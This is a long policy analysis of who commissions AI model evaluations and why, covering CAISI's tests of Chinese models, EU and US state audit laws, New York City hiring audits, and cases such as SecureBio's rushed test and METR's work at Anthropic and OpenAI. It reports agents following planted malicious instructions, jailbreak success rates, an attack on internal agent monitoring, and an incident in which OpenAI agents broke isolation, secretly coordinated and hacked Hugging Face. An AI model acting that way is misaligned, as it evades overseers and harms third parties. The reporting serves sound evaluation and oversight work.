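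A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to ask the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible, after reports that officials had told it to stop. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

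Secret results can't reassure the public or help a business choose a model, so this shift fits national security better than either of those aims. But secrecy can also spare American companies embarrassment. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes critics' fears that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money.

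The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It had no permanent director in November 2026. The administration had pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned a few months later. The centre also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government would presumably have funded and staffed the centre better if it saw it as a main defence against dangerous AI, though the NSA may now be doing more of the work out of public view.

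### Chinese models as a test of purpose

Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. It also asks CAISI to assess American systems, but NIST's summary of the plan mentions publication only for Chinese ones. If the purpose is national security, CAISI should choose Chinese models that Americans use or attackers could use and test them for risks, but if it is to help American companies compete, CAISI should compare quality and price.

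In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek was a sensible choice because downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

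These results are useful to a company deciding whether to build on DeepSeek. They matter less for deliberate misuse, because anyone can download an open model and train it to stop refusing.

CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Price matters somewhat for security, because cheaper models spread faster and the plan asks CAISI to track the adoption of foreign AI. But Lutnick drew a commercial conclusion. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The published summary includes no test of whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although assessing such dangers is supposed to be part of CAISI's core work.

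The second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, was even less about danger. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it used a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as questions. The method estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ by finding the values that best fit the results, assuming that a model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

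CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier.

Each field has equal weight, so hacking accounts for only a fifth of this score, the same as mathematics. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of who is ahead in AI but a poor measure of the threat from a particular model. CAISI reported no tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards.

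The evaluators seem to have been honest, whatever their governments wanted. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Although the US government promotes American AI, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists among its main findings that the model was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI separately estimated that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The two institutes used different methods, so the gap between their estimates is weak evidence of American bias.

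The third evaluation fits a security purpose best. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and AISI jointly published on 23 July, concentrated on the hacking ability of a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, and leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

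In the other test, a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping. An attacker could download such a model and run it privately, so these results give companies with weak defences a good reason to improve them.

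Press coverage treated the low score as a Chinese defeat. However, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, models that score higher on a hacking test are potentially more dangerous, and the institutes did not name them. A fair reason to treat the two groups differently is that the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them switched on. Still, readers learned which Chinese model could break into a weakly defended network but not which American model could do it much better.

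CAISI's choice of Chinese targets therefore fits a national security motive reasonably well, but industrial advantage better explains what it chooses to publish. Budd praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones, and the Kimi K3 assessment appeared six weeks after the reported order to stop publishing. That exception to the order may have other explanations, since Britain was a joint author and the model was already public. But most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations remain private, and a policy of publishing results about rivals while keeping most results about domestic companies confidential would flatter the domestic companies even if every individual result were accurate.

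### Letting a firm run the tests

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside firm authorised to evaluate models on its behalf. The two would design the tests together, and Scale would run them. Any developer could volunteer a model, then decide whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts.

Scale argued that its agreement with the institute would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities and let small developers take part. The institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policies. The announcement mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding, and tests of these subjects measure a product's quality more than its dangers. Scale also told developers that they could use the results to improve performance before release. The agreement therefore seems meant more to set standards and serve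 industry than to prevent catastrophe.

Optional sharing would also have distorted the evidence for those standards. Suppose 100 models take a test and 20 fail. If developers share every pass but only a quarter of the failures, the government sees 80 passes and five failures. It would estimate the failure rate at about 6% when the true rate is 20%.

Scale also had a possible conflict of interest. Its main business is providing training data for AI, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes, so Scale could have tested models trained on its own data.

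The agreement is an example of what researchers at Oxford and elsewhere call a government-contractor collaboration. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three alternatives, in which the government develops the evaluation itself, gives a grant to a third party, or leaves the work to an AI company. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing between them, which are used first to identify who is capable of developing a given evaluation and then to identify who is suitable. For example, an AI company may know its model best but have a conflict of interest. A test that depends on classified knowledge of weapons seems to belong with a government.

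This taxonomy concerns who creates a test, though the line between creating and running one can blur. The difference matters for commissioning because AISI can write an excellent test and still be unable to run it on an unreleased model. To support a wider market of evaluators, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend accreditation, public tools and brokers who would introduce evaluators to AI companies.

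### Joint tests and the EU AI Office

National institutes also test models together, and these joint exercises can show who controls a shared commission. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan and colleagues examined all three joint exercises that the international network had published by October 2026. They recorded what each of the ten member institutes did and compared this with 12 African evaluation projects. Three researchers separately coded the public documents for the African projects.

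They distinguished two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models, on terms that a provider can't withdraw at will. Combining the two gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the resources | African projects | Example |
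|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | 4 | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no resources used | 5 | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages run on donated computing credits |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs tests that others designed | 0 | EU AI Office |

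Kenya's institute took on more work in the joint exercises without gaining much control. In the second exercise, in February 2025, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By the third, in July, they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The reports list Kenyan staff as authors but mention no right for Kenya to rerun the tests.

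This arrangement may have made the results worse. In the third exercise, AI models scored many of the answers, and they disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues don't claim that Kenya's lack of control caused the errors.

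A shortage of money doesn't fully explain the division of labour. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded role in running models in any of the exercises, and its work closely resembled Kenya's. Canada may have chosen this, and the reports may leave out some of a junior partner's work. One of the paper's main findings, that control of resources goes with independence, follows partly from its coding, which counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative finding is that none of the African projects achieved more than partial independence through control of design alone.

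By contrast, Singapore's AI Safety Institute helped lead all three exercises. In the second, it tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on its own platform. Both models were open, so the institute didn't need special access from their developers. It also wrote the guide for human reviewers and the software that calculated the scores. Japan's institute co-led the second exercise, translated the questions and ran some tests of its own.

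Setting standards is a likely motive for Singapore. Whoever writes the scoring guide decides what counts as a dangerous answer, and other countries may later adopt the guide because it already exists. A small country without a frontier developer can gain influence this way for much less money than it would take to build a rival to GPT-6. The joint tests would be a poor way to catch a dangerous model before release, since the named models in the first two exercises were already available to download.

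The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The act allows the Commission to demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it, so the office does not have to rely on developers' goodwill as AISI does. The office also uses outside groups, including METR, which advises it under contract, and the donor-funded projects at Apart Research and FAR.AI.

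In the third joint exercise, the office's staff ran hacking tests and helped analyse the records, but the reports don't mention them taking part in the design. That exercise took place in 2025, before the office's enforcement powers took effect, so it may not reflect what the office does now. Unlike AISI and CAISI, a regulator may evaluate a model because it needs evidence against the developer. It would then have to defend the test's design against the developer's lawyers, which would be harder if someone else had designed it.

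Britain helped lead all three joint exercises and ran its own tests in each, so Adan and colleagues placed its institute, AISI, among those with the most control. That control does not extend to unreleased models. By their definition, an evaluator lacks full control of its resources if a provider can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Despite its £66 million a year, AISI therefore has the same basic problem in its most important work as the team behind AfroBench.

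## Evaluations required by law

Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 before Britain had tested it because no law required the company to wait. Several legislatures have started to take that choice away from developers, though most still let the developer pick its evaluator. The table lists the main rules in force or enacted by early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | From | Who chooses and pays the evaluator |
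|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models offered in the EU | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Developer, which may use its own staff |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that signed the safety chapter | Have outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions | As for the act | Developer chooses and would normally pay |
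| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | January 2026 | Developer, if it uses one |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same | January 2027 | Developer, if it uses one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Hire an outside auditor every year | January 2028 | Developer |
| China's interim measures | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Carry out a security assessment | August 2023 | Provider, which may use its own staff |

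### Europe's act and its code

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and attack it to find weaknesses, but it doesn't require the developer to bring in outsiders. The act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

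The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter called the code a voluntary tool for complying with the act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the act in some other way. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would not automatically break the law, but it would lose its easiest proof of compliance and could expect questions from the Commission.

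The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the appendix, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

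Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste evaluators' time, and evaluators are scarce. But the developer makes the first judgement in each case, deciding which earlier model to use for comparison and when to start looking for an evaluator. A developer motivated only by compliance would use the exceptions as often as the Commission allowed, so it would be useful to publish the share of new models for which signatories claim an exception.

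### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer in almost the same words, as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but the three states differ on audits.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required annual third-party audits. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the bill's successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), left out the audit requirement. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), large developers must instead publish a report with each new model, in which they summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could still comply by reporting that it used none.

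The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same disclosure. According to its preamble, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them published enough information. New York therefore turned a voluntary practice into a duty, much as theorists of "soft law" would expect. An earlier version of the act also required an annual independent audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), legislators quietly removed this requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. A company that opposes a compulsory audit may still be interested in testing and only want to keep control of the terms.

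*A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in July 2026, would bring back annual checks. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, but from 2029 they could hire only those accredited by the state.

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking.

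The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to test a model. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit is only as demanding as the framework. If Halden, the invented developer, promises virus tests by outside evaluators before every release, its auditor will look for them, but a promise of tests "as appropriate" may leave the auditor little to check.

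Halden must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, whereas the New York bill would let officials inspect the full report.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1.5 million more than a superficial one. A developer that cared only about the fine would buy the superficial audit even if the state were certain to reject it. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, so the developer would then buy the thorough audit only if the state rejected superficial ones more than half the time. Bad publicity could cost a developer far more than either fine, but that would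 be a reason to protect its reputation rather than to comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. According to the news service MLex (2026), they argued that more capable systems need new standards. They may believe this, but both companies already worked extensively with outside evaluators, so the law would probably burden them less than rivals that didn't. They have also been pressing Congress for a national law, and a moderate state law is a convenient model for one.

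California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the act, which has a state agency set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verifiers and allows the company under assessment to pay them at market rates. The act states that nobody has to hire a verifier, and the software industry group BSA welcomed the late amendments that made this clear. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that meets the standards identified under the act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives developers a reason to buy audits as a form of insurance, the motive Wallace described.

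Congress had passed no equivalent by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### China's security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

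A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out the tests, which the provider can run itself or hire an outside firm to run. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the dangers listed in the standard concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and the leaking of personal information, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it could help someone grow a virus.

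The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China also questioned companies' models directly during the approval process. In practice, the Chinese state acts as an outside evaluator before release, mainly to control what models tell the public. DeepSeek and Alibaba presumably went through this process for their chatbots, yet the Future of Life Institute found no details of outside testing before the release of their latest models. Counts based on developers' publications can therefore omit evaluations that the law required.

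### Does any law require an outside evaluator?

In September 2026, NPR reported that no law mandated third-party evaluations and that the EU's AI Act only recommended them. That same month, Charnock and colleagues cited the EU code and the Illinois law as examples of regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation. The two accounts can be reconciled, although they appear to conflict.

Illinois had enacted its law in July, but developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028, and the auditor will examine compliance rather than a model. The code's commitment already applied, but only to companies that had signed the code. NPR was therefore right that no American or European statute then in force required a developer to have outsiders test its models. Its wording could, however, mislead readers into thinking that legislators had enacted no audit duty at all, or that outside evaluation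 was only a suggestion for the code's signatories. In China, officials do test models, though the written rules let companies assess themselves.

No law required Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators when they promised to do so in September 2026, but they may have made the promise to prepare for such a law.

### New York City's hiring audits

Nobody can yet see how developers behave under the Illinois law, but New York City has required audits of another kind of AI since 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex no more than a year before using it. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

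The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, but might have to explain the figure in court.

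The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside an interview can decide, without telling anyone, that the interview matters more and that the law doesn't apply.

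Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers pointed out that these low counts don't necessarily mean mass disobedience, because outsiders can't tell how many of the employers used tools covered by the law. If all 391 did, about 5% had posted an audit. If only 20 did, 90% had. The researchers call this problem "null compliance." Economists studying voluntary disclosure have met the same problem.

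Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools meet that level, or perhaps the law worked and employers fixed or abandoned the ones that didn't. Employers with poor ratios may also have decided that their tools fell outside the law. A lawyer could easily recommend this, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case much more expensive than the fine. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use counts as a separate violation.

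Enforcement did little to change this calculation. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Those cases still needed investigation, but they make it less plausible that most employers that published no audit had nothing to audit.

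In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. They hope the public will appreciate audits more as mandates expand. New York City mandated audits with little oversight, and its experience supports their case for requiring both. It gives less support to their hope about public appreciation, since few job applicants would have come across an audit.

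### Why frontier developers may behave differently

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, while New York has many employers, most of them obscure. Illinois will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it. Whether a company has to register depends on its revenue and computing power rather than, as in New York, on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Reporters will notice if a developer on the list posts no audit.

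The audits also differ in how much judgment they require. Calculating an impact ratio takes simple arithmetic once the employer has supplied the data. There is no comparable figure for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and an Illinois auditor has to judge whether a company has "substantially complied" with a framework that the company wrote. A frontier developer is therefore less likely than an employer to avoid the audit, and more likely to make it easy to pass. Developers have discretion mainly over the wording of the framework, the choice of auditor and the redactions.

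Frontier developers also have incentives beyond the law. A disaster could destroy the whole company, and they tested for biological and hacking dangers before they had to. The 18 posted audits, however, give little sign that employers wanted to publish bias audits voluntarily. Local Law 144 therefore shows what can happen when compliance is the main motive and enforcement is weak, and it would be a mistake to apply its 5% figure to frontier AI.

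### Testing motives with a deadline

A legal deadline could help show whether a developer commissions evaluations to comply with the law or for other reasons. A developer that only wants to comply will probably commission few evaluations until a legal requirement becomes likely, buy what the rule requires in time for the deadline, and stop if the rule is dropped. The other motives give a developer no reason to time its evaluations around the law.

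Counting evaluations before and after the deadline isn't enough, because outside testing might have grown anyway. A better method compares developers that the law covers with developers it doesn't. Suppose covered developers go from two outside evaluations per model to five, while the others go from two to three. The general trend accounts for one of the three extra evaluations, which leaves two that the law may have caused:

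(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2

This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful for frontier AI. Companies that earn less than $500 million a year seldom train comparable models, and those that do may copy the leaders. Developers that refused to sign the EU code are another possible comparison group, but they may have refused because they already disliked outside scrutiny.

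The sample would also be small. If five covered developers each released four models a year, there would be 20 releases a year to study. Suppose outsiders tested 10 of the 20 in the year before the deadline and 14 of the 20 in the year after. Even if the law had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The test is also harder to interpret because developers may act before the duty begins. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors now, because few firms combine knowledge of AI safety with formal audit experience and financial independence. Researchers who treat 2028 as the start of the duty will count a developer that hires an auditor in 2027 as acting voluntarily. They could count from the law's enactment in July 2026 instead, but the following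 months also brought the EU's enforcement powers, several alarming incidents and the White House accord. An increase in evaluations that autumn would therefore be consistent with all three motives.

No published data yet allow a proper test. The Illinois audits haven't begun, and the EU code has no clean comparison period because many of its signatories were already using outside evaluators. The dates of individual evaluations give some hints. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. New York finalised its law that month without an audit requirement, and Illinois had not yet enacted one. The work therefore can't have been commissioned to comply with an American audit law then in force, though an expectation of future laws might have contributed.

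Better evidence about why developers commission evaluations should start to accumulate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators with each new model, and researchers can compare those disclosures with earlier system cards. Illinois requires a yearly audit of compliance, but no outside test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. After 2028, researchers can also check whether developers continue evaluations like this that Illinois doesn't require. If developers buy the audit and cut back on such tests, their earlier testing was probably motivated more by the expectation of a law, or by the wish for approval, than by concern about the danger.

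They can also look at training runs. A developer that trains its next model with just under 10²⁶ operations, when it has the chips and money for a larger one, may be trying to avoid being covered by the law.

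## Individual commissions examined

Until the Illinois audits begin, individual commissions are better evidence of motives than the laws are. A well-documented case can show what terms a developer and an evaluator agreed on and how pressure on the evaluator works in practice, but not how common such terms or pressure are. Five recent cases are unusually well documented. All of them involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and they became public because the evaluator discloses its terms, the developer announced the deal, or something went wrong. A developer that quietly hired an outside evaluator and fixed a flaw the evaluator found would leave no such record, nor would a developer that never commissioned an evaluation.

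Four of the cases are commissions, and the fifth is a dispute over employees who dealt with an evaluator.

| Commission | Requests | Pays | Sets scope | Grants access | Publishes | Can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio tests OpenAI's Astra | Agreed between the two | Not stated | SecureBio, within the time OpenAI allowed | OpenAI | SecureBio | OpenAI |
| METR attacks Anthropic's internal monitoring | Not stated | METR's donors | Not stated | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |
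| METR and Redwood Research investigate an incident at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, plus free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Anthropic |

### Four working days for SecureBio

SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, but had four, spread over six calendar days. NPR reports that SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment.

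SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, works at the research non-profit Transluce. SecureBio had four business days, while 20 are often necessary according to the standard. AEF-1 couldn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let outsiders see how little it had.

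SecureBio probably disclosed the terms as a matter of routine rather than in protest, since it follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every model assessment it conducts. OpenAI presumably didn't object, since the contract excerpts it published in 2025 treat the terms of an agreement as confidential. A company that cared only about appearances would have had an obvious reason to keep these terms private.

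Having only four days limited what SecureBio could find. It had time for something like the quick automated tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs first, but hardly for the weeks of closer testing that the institute does after a worrying result.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluation that takes 20 business days wouldn't fit into that time, even if the evaluator dropped all its other work. Kasten expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the developers, who "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down an offer of four days may not get any time at all.

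Developers often finish the version they mean to release only shortly before the launch, and a test of an earlier version may miss abilities that the last stage of training adds. But developers choose the launch date, so they can delay it to allow more testing. In the earlier example of a developer that earned $100 million from a model and paid for all the harm the model did, a perfect test was worth $45 million and an error-prone one $22 million. Suppose the $100 million arrives evenly over a year and the developer loses whatever it would have earned during a delay. Another 16 business days would then cost about $6 million, so waiting would be worthwhile if it recovered more than about a quarter of the $23 million difference in value between the two tests. A developer that paid for only a tenth of the harm, and couldn't repair the flaw, would have no reason to wait.

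The timing therefore fits legitimation better than risk management, since a developer can name a respected specialist even if the test was hurried. Compliance may also have been a motive, because OpenAI has signed the EU code, which asks for outside evaluators. But OpenAI also runs its own biology tests, and if it had already studied the danger thoroughly, a short outside test could still have helped manage risk. OpenAI's motives would be clearer if it had explained why SecureBio lost the fifth day, or what it would have done about a bad result on the fourth.

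NPR doesn't report whether SecureBio accepted OpenAI's usual offer of payment. Money seems to have mattered less than time in this case. A charitable foundation could have covered the full cost without giving SecureBio any more time.

### METR's three weeks inside Anthropic

METR's attack on Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues.

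Developers increasingly use AI agents for their own research and programming, and monitoring is supposed to catch any harmful actions the agents take. A full assessment would examine whether the monitors cover all the important activity and reliably flag harm, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly. METR's pilot found weaknesses, but it covered only some of the monitoring systems, so it did not establish how well Anthropic's monitoring worked as a whole. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model from outside would have had little chance of finding these weaknesses.

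Of the four commissions, this one fits a risk management motive best. Hardly any customers had heard of internal agent monitoring in March, and the hacking incidents that made it a public issue did not happen until the summer. A developer looking for approval would more likely have picked a danger that people already worried about. Compliance is also a poor explanation, since no American audit law was in force.

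Anthropic may still have acted from fairly narrow self-interest. It could repair a monitoring flaw without delaying a launch, and an agent that misbehaved inside the company would hurt Anthropic before anyone else. Even a developer that ignored most of the harm it caused to strangers would want to know about such flaws. The pilot also cost little, since it involved one outsider for three weeks, and Anthropic could later present it as a sign of openness. However, METR reported publicly that it had found weaknesses, and Anthropic must have known this was likely when it gave a professional attacker access.

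METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold if it disliked the result. Anthropic could still have declined to invite METR back, but in October it gave METR much deeper access.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next embedded assessment came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and two METR employees and a Redwood employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

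The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed began in that period. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It had seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, whether the hacking test contributed, what happened in what order, and how the agents collaborated, reasoned and hid their actions.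 Fortune reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and none of the seven questions covered why it didn't know.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They couldn't question the model that did most of the damage or retrieve infrastructure data themselves, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But OpenAI provided more when they asked. It had planned a single two-day visit, during which the investigators worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had selected the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they noted gaps in their second report, OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a wider set of 1,196 records. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

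The three investigators had far too little time to read everything. If they had divided the messages and files among themselves and worked eight hours a day on site, they would have had about seven seconds for each and no time for the much longer records of the agents' reasoning. They handed much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that these assistants often described the attackers' conduct too charitably and made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. It couldn't rule out that the assistants had lied, but judged that the team couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without them.

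METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It couldn't pay salaries with the credits, so they were less of an inducement than a fee of the same size. The bigger concern is that OpenAI supplied the main tool for analysing the evidence, when both the company and the tool were under investigation.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. In their private report to OpenAI, the investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR had noted it.

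METR had refused OpenAI's money but still relied on good relations with companies, including OpenAI, and this affected this report too. The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this caution, since a report that frightened every other developer away could leave the public knowing less in the long run. But readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

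OpenAI seems to have had more than one motive. It invited the investigators back twice, with better data each time, which is consistent with wanting to understand what had happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the investigators' assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures.

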